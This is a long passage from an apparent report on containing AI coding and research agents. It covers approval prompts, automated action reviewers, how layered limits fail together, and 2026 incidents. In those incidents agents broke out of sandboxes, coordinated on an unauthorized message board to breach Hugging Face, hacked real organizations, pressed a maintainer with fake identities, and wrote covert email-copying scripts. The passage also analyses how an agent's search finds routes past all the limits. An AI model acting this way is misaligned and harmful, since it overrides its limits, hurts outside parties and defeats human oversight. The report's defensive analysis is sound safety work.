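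Their agent gives each candidate policy a weight. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. At other times, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. It takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

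With this method, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks tend to zero. The speed depends on *n*, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed upper bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks like *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps. If one measurement is enough, the bound falls to 10% after a million steps. With ten measurements, it is still 72% at that point and takes 10⁴² steps to reach 10%.

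An agent may do better than the theorem guarantees, but describing a coding session would take far more than ten numbers. The theorem shows that an agent can safely learn to ask less often under these conditions, but a company can't use it to work out how many prompts to remove. In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to agents that must also earn reward while their actions permanently change the environment.

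Using a "don't ask again" button means assuming that one approved command is a good guide to the others that match the same rule. This is reasonable for a command that only formats code, but two commands that start with "python" may have completely different effects.

### The Mentee agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed the Mentee agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, in response to their theorem about agents that never stop exploring. Mentee explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions.

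Mentee assigns probabilities to the ways its environment might work and to the policies its mentor might follow. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over for a while. The higher the estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot, and its probability of handing control to the mentor tends to zero. By then, it can accurately predict how well the mentor's policy would do, and it would change its behavior if its own policy were worse. Its performance therefore eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof also requires that Mentee not give the distant future more weight as time passes.

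The researchers tested Mentee on a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor. It also did better than three agents that kept exploring for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

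The guarantees for Mentee and for Plaut and colleagues' agent both compare the agent with a mentor, so neither is worth much if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues write that it may be better to avoid an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and always answers, and so never gets tired or distracted.

Mentee's guarantee is weaker in that a trustworthy mentor makes only Mentee's exploration safe. Mentee may still draw the wrong conclusion from what it has learned and destroy itself while pursuing reward.

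### Blocking actions in Atari games

In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues tested something closer to approval than to a mentor showing the agent what to do. A person watched a program learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe, which the researchers had defined for each game. The researchers then trained a second program to copy the person's decisions so that the person could stop watching. The second program blocked catastrophes that were easy to recognize but failed to block some of the more complex ones.

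Cohen, Catt and Hutter think blocking is better than their own method if the person can recognize risky actions, because it interferes less with an agent that is doing well. They doubt that people can always do this. Someone may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and then fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. For example, a developer might approve an obscure one-line command that empties a folder, even though they would never write it themselves.

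### How well people review an agent's requests

Research on earlier kinds of permission request gives some reason to doubt how well human approval works. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to the permissions shown when they installed an app, and few understood them.

Anthropic ran the largest experiment so far on human approval of coding agents' actions, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in the session, and about 5% did after seeing 50 or more prompts.

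This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in people doing badly, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better with more information. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send the auditor that file. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

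Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

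More information was associated with fewer harmful approvals, but reviewers took at least twice as long with the two fullest interfaces as with the short description. The adjusted rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower when the interface stated the consequence than with the log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best interface, reviewers approved about one in four harmful requests.

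The volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests with the simplest prompt, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that reviewing requests was their only task. On average, half the requests they saw were harmful, which also gave them much more reason to look closely. A developer who sees one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones is more like Anthropic's testers.

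Supervision can also make people more cautious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

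People may not notice when their attention slips. In interviews and surveys for *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described giving up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found in a preliminary study of 12 people that users did not necessarily notice such lapses as they happened, even though they could describe them. Asking users whether they read approval prompts is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

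### What a high acceptance rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, though its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the figure as 93%. Neither figure shows that people aren't paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose the reviewer misses a share *m* of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses a share *r* of the harmless ones. Then

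$$\text{acceptance rate}=(1-h)(1-r)+hm$$

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves everything without looking accepts 100%. The acceptance rate therefore barely distinguishes a reviewer who stops every harmful action from one who stops none. A rate of 97% could even mean that the reviewer is too suspicious.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it still refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent did something harmful that its user hadn't asked for.

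Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests, and thinks this suggests that many people approve permission requests by reflex. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, but has little reason to reject a command that lists files.

Changes over time are ambiguous for a similar reason. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied how people reviewed pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. This looks like habituation, but the agents were updated during the study, so reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it had improved.

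Experienced users may also oversee agents in ways other than approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and checked the results. A developer who approves every command might still catch a mistake in one of these ways, although checking the results is too late to prevent an irreversible action.

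The best way to measure a reviewer's attention is to include requests known to be harmful and count how many the reviewer refuses, as Anthropic did. A company could do the same with its own staff, using fake requests that can't run.

### Fewer prompts, plans and delays

The simplest remedy is to ask people for approval less often. A sandbox, for example, reduced prompts by 84% at Anthropic. But Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts. If they are typical, removing most prompts would help somewhat, but human approval would still be a weak safeguard.

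People can also approve a plan for the whole task. The high rejection rate suggests that users at least engage with plans, and a plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. But a plan can't include steps the agent hasn't thought of yet, such as the PocketOS deletion. Approving a plan would have helped there only if the agent had been forced to stop and ask before departing from it.

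A system can help by making the reviewer wait before approving an action, or by delaying the action after approval. Shavit and colleagues raise as an open question whether minimum review times could prevent rubber-stamping. A forced wait gives reviewers time to read the request, but they may well spend it on something else.

Delaying the action itself seems more promising, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem immediately. The 48-hour delay that Railway later added to its API would have given Crane time to cancel the PocketOS deletion. But it also makes every legitimate deletion take two days. Delays also don't suit actions that are useful only if they happen quickly, such as shutting down a server during an attack.

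### Automated review with escalation

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether the agent's next action should run. In August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans.

According to Anthropic, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Most other actions first go through a fast check by a classifier, which blocks readily. If this check flags an action, the classifier re-evaluates it with more careful reasoning and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval.

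When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If it is running where no user can answer, the program shuts down.

In tests, this process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would interrupt the agent about 20 times as often.

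In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history. A user who reviews the action has an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant.

Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers saw. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%. This suggests that asking an inattentive person to confirm auto mode's decisions adds very little protection.

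Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Another language model also judged how serious the harm was.

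OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its use inside the company with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer requests for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

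Escalation brings in a person only after the automated reviewer has refused an action, so the person can correct a refusal that was too cautious. If the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful action, the action runs without anyone being asked. To catch such errors, a system would also have to send people some of the actions the reviewer approved, such as all irreversible ones above a certain cost.

OpenAI warns that its own testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that nobody should treat the reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

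## Whether the limits hold together against mistakes and against search

An operator can combine narrow permissions, a sandbox and human approval. A harmful action then does damage only if it gets past all three limits, so even mediocre limits may together stop nearly all harmful actions if they rarely miss the same ones.

In an invented example, an agent proposes a harmful action once in every 1,000 actions. Its permissions leave 10% of those harmful actions possible, the person who approves its requests misses 20%, and the sandbox fails to contain 10%. Suppose the failures are independent, so that getting past one limit makes an action no more likely to get past another. The chance of harm per action is then

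$$\frac{1}{1000}\times 0.1\times 0.2\times 0.1 = 2\times 10^{-6}$$

or two in a million. Over 100,000 actions, the chance of at least one harm is about 18%.

Now suppose the permissions, the sandbox and the reviewer all miss exactly the same harmful actions. Each limit has the same miss rate as before, but one harmful action in ten now does damage. The chance of harm rises to one in 10,000 per action, which makes harm almost certain over 100,000 actions.

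| How the failures overlap | Chance of harm per action | Chance of harm in 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 in a million | 18% |
| 1% of harmful actions pass every limit, the rest independent | 12 in a million | 69% |
| The same actions pass every limit | 100 in a million | Over 99.99% |

A small overlap is enough to make harm more likely than not. In general, if *h* is the chance that the agent proposes a harmful action, then

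$$p = h\, m_1\, m_{2\mid 1}\, m_{3\mid 1,2}$$

where *m*₁ is the miss rate of one limit, *m*₂|₁ is the miss rate of another among the harmful actions that got past it, and so on. With independent failures, training the reviewer to miss only 10% would halve the harm. With complete overlap it would change nothing, because the reviewer would still miss the 10% that matter.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is one of the few to measure such an overlap. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16. Commands that look harmless to a language model may well look harmless to people too.

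Mistakes can also make limits fail together. An agent that mistakes the production database for a test copy may tell the reviewer that deleting it is routine cleanup, and the token it uses may have been issued for that kind of cleanup. The benefit of adding layers therefore depends on how often they fail together, and an operator can't work that out from each layer's miss rate alone.

### When an agent searches

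If an agent names the wrong folder by chance and gets an error, that refusal doesn't make its next random mistake any more likely to get through a gap in the sandbox. The harmful actions it proposes over a year will vary at random, and most will be blocked by at least one limit.

An agent searching for a way to finish its task uses the error from a blocked action to choose what to try next. It drops routes that fail and continues with those that work, so if it succeeds, it does so with an action that every limit missed. This can happen even if the limits share no flaw, because the search picks out the cases in which they all fail. It can also happen when the agent doesn't intend harm, which is why many people see optimization as the main danger.

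With the independent miss rates above, one harmful action in 500 gets past all three limits. If an agent tries different routes and each has that chance of working, it has an even chance of success after 347 attempts and an 86% chance after 1,000. If it can get past the limits one at a time and keep its progress, it needs 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 attempts on average, instead of 500. If it leaves a note about what worked, the next agent may need only one attempt.

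All of this assumes that a route exists, which it doesn't if the operator has made the harm inaccessible from the start.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It wanted to find out what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products, including the automated reviewer described earlier. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not running either.

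Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their method, so the attack did not raise their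 scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to OpenAI, its customer data and products were unaffected.

The sandboxes were separate, but all of them could reach the same internal service for installing software, so a weakness in that service weakened every sandbox. The message board had a similar effect, because an agent that found it no longer had to search alone. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Some others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

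Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. After agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared service, but the people in charge didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and started a new message board. The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

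OpenAI has since strengthened its sandboxes and is separating its networks so that a single compromised service doesn't give access to the internet. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model is trained or tested with tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, which it says came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

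### Tests at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to find hidden text in a simulated network. According to their prompt, they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left them connected. Anthropic had also left out the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, although the models had their usual safety training.

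In four runs, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organization's production data. In another run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic tried to contact the organizations but reached only two, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic later found another incident. It happened in January but came to light only in August, despite the earlier review, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four incidents to the same misconfiguration. Six runs in 141,006 would be about one in 23,500, but the review missed one incident and may have missed more.

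The mistake about internet access removed two protections at once. It opened the network, and it made the models less cautious by giving them reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. One model noted that publishing its software on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and published it. Another recognized that its target was real and continued anyway, while the newest of the three stopped.

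In July, Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the models the right goals and values. In September, it described the models' actions as misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models pursued no goal beyond the exercise and didn't coordinate with other agents. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has added a classifier that can block a tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

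The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behavior in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

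AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so this was not a sandbox escape. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

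In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access, checks that tasks are solvable, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

These events are weak evidence about how often permissions, approval and sandboxes fail together, because the testers had switched off or left out several of these layers. The events also all happened in hacking exercises, where a model's job is to break into something. A coding agent that updates a website has much less reason to look for weaknesses in other people's systems.

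### Later findings

Anthropic has since tested agents on ordinary tasks with Siren, an evaluation it published in November 2026. Each agent works in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something useful for its task sits just outside. A second sandbox surrounds the first so that an agent that leaves can do no real damage. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models left the sandbox, tried to leave, or looked outside it in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. They rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

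So clear instructions help a great deal against this kind of search, but the remaining risk adds up for anyone who runs many agents. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of leaving a weak sandbox on each task, it would have about an 87% chance of leaving at least once in 100 tasks.

In an October test, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents the opposite kind of instruction, repeatedly telling them never to stop. Their task was impossible because they had to get official answers to nonexistent problems from a mathematics benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. About 40 agents probed Epoch's live website, and some returned to it after the researchers had moved the experiment to a local copy, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs said it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

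In another case OpenAI reported, which ynet described around the beginning of October, an agent found a way onto the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be completely isolated. Monitoring detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept running for more than two hours. The alarm and the stop both have to work here, so an alarm is not a backup if the stop fails. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

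### Whether containment can hold

People disagree about what the events of 2026 mean for containment. Some think the limits were badly built and good engineering can fix them. Others think no limit will hold against a sufficiently capable agent with any channel to the outside.

Supporters of the engineering view can point to an ordinary failure in each case. Anthropic's tests had an open internet connection that nobody had checked. AISI had granted internet access without monitoring designed for the test. OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

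Anthropic also has some evidence that well-built sandboxes work. When it searched recent internal tests of unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden resources. Models had exploited several misconfigurations, but without compromising any outside system. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security firm Forescout, compares such gaps to familiar ones, like a forgotten network connection that bypasses a firewall.

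OpenAI's figures are less reassuring than they look. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the breach, so the monitors would be expected to do well on that breach. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the main message board.

The case against containment is that defenders have to close every route, including routes through undiscovered flaws, while an agent needs only one. In July, agents used previously unknown flaws, and they regained internet access within days of OpenAI's repairs. More capable models will presumably find such flaws faster. Darya Kaviani, one of the researchers behind Siren, told Wired that models will keep finding new weaknesses even as companies strengthen their systems, according to ETV Bharat.

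Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees the July breach as a loss of control and asks how people can "retain power forever" over systems far more powerful than themselves. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the breach a major warning shot and possibly the last.

It's also hard to run a useful agent without any outside channel. Even if its only output is a report, a person will read it and may act on it. AISI's agent tried to persuade a maintainer to accept code that it could not add itself. An agent that could reliably persuade people could use them to act outside the sandbox without exploiting a flaw in it.

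The claim that no limit holds is hard to test because, whenever a limit does hold, proponents can say the agent wasn't capable enough. The claim also treats all channels alike. A program that can only answer yes or no to a fixed question can still mislead the person who asked, but it can't send out a database in one message. How much an agent can do depends on what messages the channel carries and what people do with them, so a narrow channel may make some harms impossible even for a very capable agent.

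Repeated tests of increasingly capable models against the same well-maintained boundary could help settle the disagreement, if the normal safeguards are on and each model can search for a long time. If the engineering view is right, breaches should become rarer as engineers make repairs, and most of the remaining ones should come from known kinds of error. If the critics are right, stronger models should keep finding new routes through boundaries that experts had considered sound, and should find them sooner. Siren can't settle this because it measures whether agents go outside when they can, in sandboxes that Anthropic deliberately weakened.

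Investigating real incidents would also help. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. The researchers would examine what drove the agents' behavior and how it arose in training and use. For instance, if agents exceeded their limits mainly because their tasks were impossible, fixing the tasks would help even without changes to the sandbox.

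So far, the engineering view explains most of what happened in July, since simple precautions were missing in every case. But the OpenAI agent that got online from a supposedly isolated environment did so after the company had begun its repairs. This suggests that one round of repairs isn't enough, though it doesn't show that containment is impossible.

### Limits on quantity

Operators can also limit how much an agent does. If the payment service enforces a $500 spending cap, an agent can't lose more than $500 in payments, whether it acts at random, makes a mistake or searches for a way to spend more. The cap has to cover all of an operator's agents together, because ten agents with separate $500 caps can lose $5,000. It doesn't prevent harms that involve no payment, such as deleting a database.

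A rate limit gives people time to react. If an agent can take at most *r* actions an hour and someone stops it after *d* hours, it takes at most *rd* actions. In the Trajectory Labs test, agents sent 36,411 requests to one test address in three hours. A limit of one request per agent per minute would have allowed about 7,200. A rate limit wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where a single request did the damage, and it does little if nobody is watching.

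A limit on unsupervised steps is the most ambitious of these ideas. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes basing regulation on it. He is mainly worried about human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Current rules often judge a model's risk by how much computation went into training it, but he argues that agents increasingly get their abilities from computation during use. Nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list every state that leads to catastrophe, but it is much easier to list an agent's possible actions and count how many it takes.

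Under Osogami's proposal, developers would first exclude actions that are dangerous on their own. An agent could then take up to *T* consecutive actions without consulting a person if there were enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carried very low risk. After *T* actions, it would have to consult a person and continue under close supervision. Developers would submit the list of actions, the limit and the safety evidence to a regulator. They would be allowed to ignore steps in the agent's reasoning and count only actions with effects outside it, such as requests to other services.

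The rule assumes that one more step adds little risk. This is often reasonable, but the last step of a harmful sequence may do the damage. Collecting good evidence would also take a long time. Showing that fewer than one run in a million is harmful requires about three million harmless runs. Raising the limit from 20 steps to 400 takes 380 extensions, or more than seven years at one extension a week. Osogami intends his proposal to slow the growth of autonomy, but he doesn't estimate how much useful work it would prevent.

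Cooperation between agents is a bigger problem. When a developer runs agents as a team, Osogami would count their actions together, but he admits he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. Something similar happened in July, when agents that OpenAI thought were isolated pooled their efforts. In the earlier example, an agent with 50 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding a route past all three limits. A thousand such agents have 50,000 attempts between them, and one success is enough if they share what they learn.

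Limits on the length of a run seem to have some effect. Wijk and colleagues report that attack activity fell sharply after many runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, although the lack of useful results also contributed. But agents about to run out of budget were easier to recruit for experiments that might ruin their own task, so a strict limit can make an agent more willing to take risks near the end. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task seems impossible, which may reduce this pressure.

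How much a step limit delays useful work depends heavily on where it is set. Suppose a task takes 400 steps of ten seconds each, or about 67 minutes, and a person takes ten minutes to respond each time the agent has to stop. A limit of 200 steps adds one interruption and ten minutes. A limit of 50 steps adds seven interruptions and 70 minutes, so the task takes about twice as long. If only 40 of the steps affect anything outside the agent's workspace and the operator counts only those, the agent can finish without stopping, but the limit no longer restricts how long it can search for a way out of the workspace.
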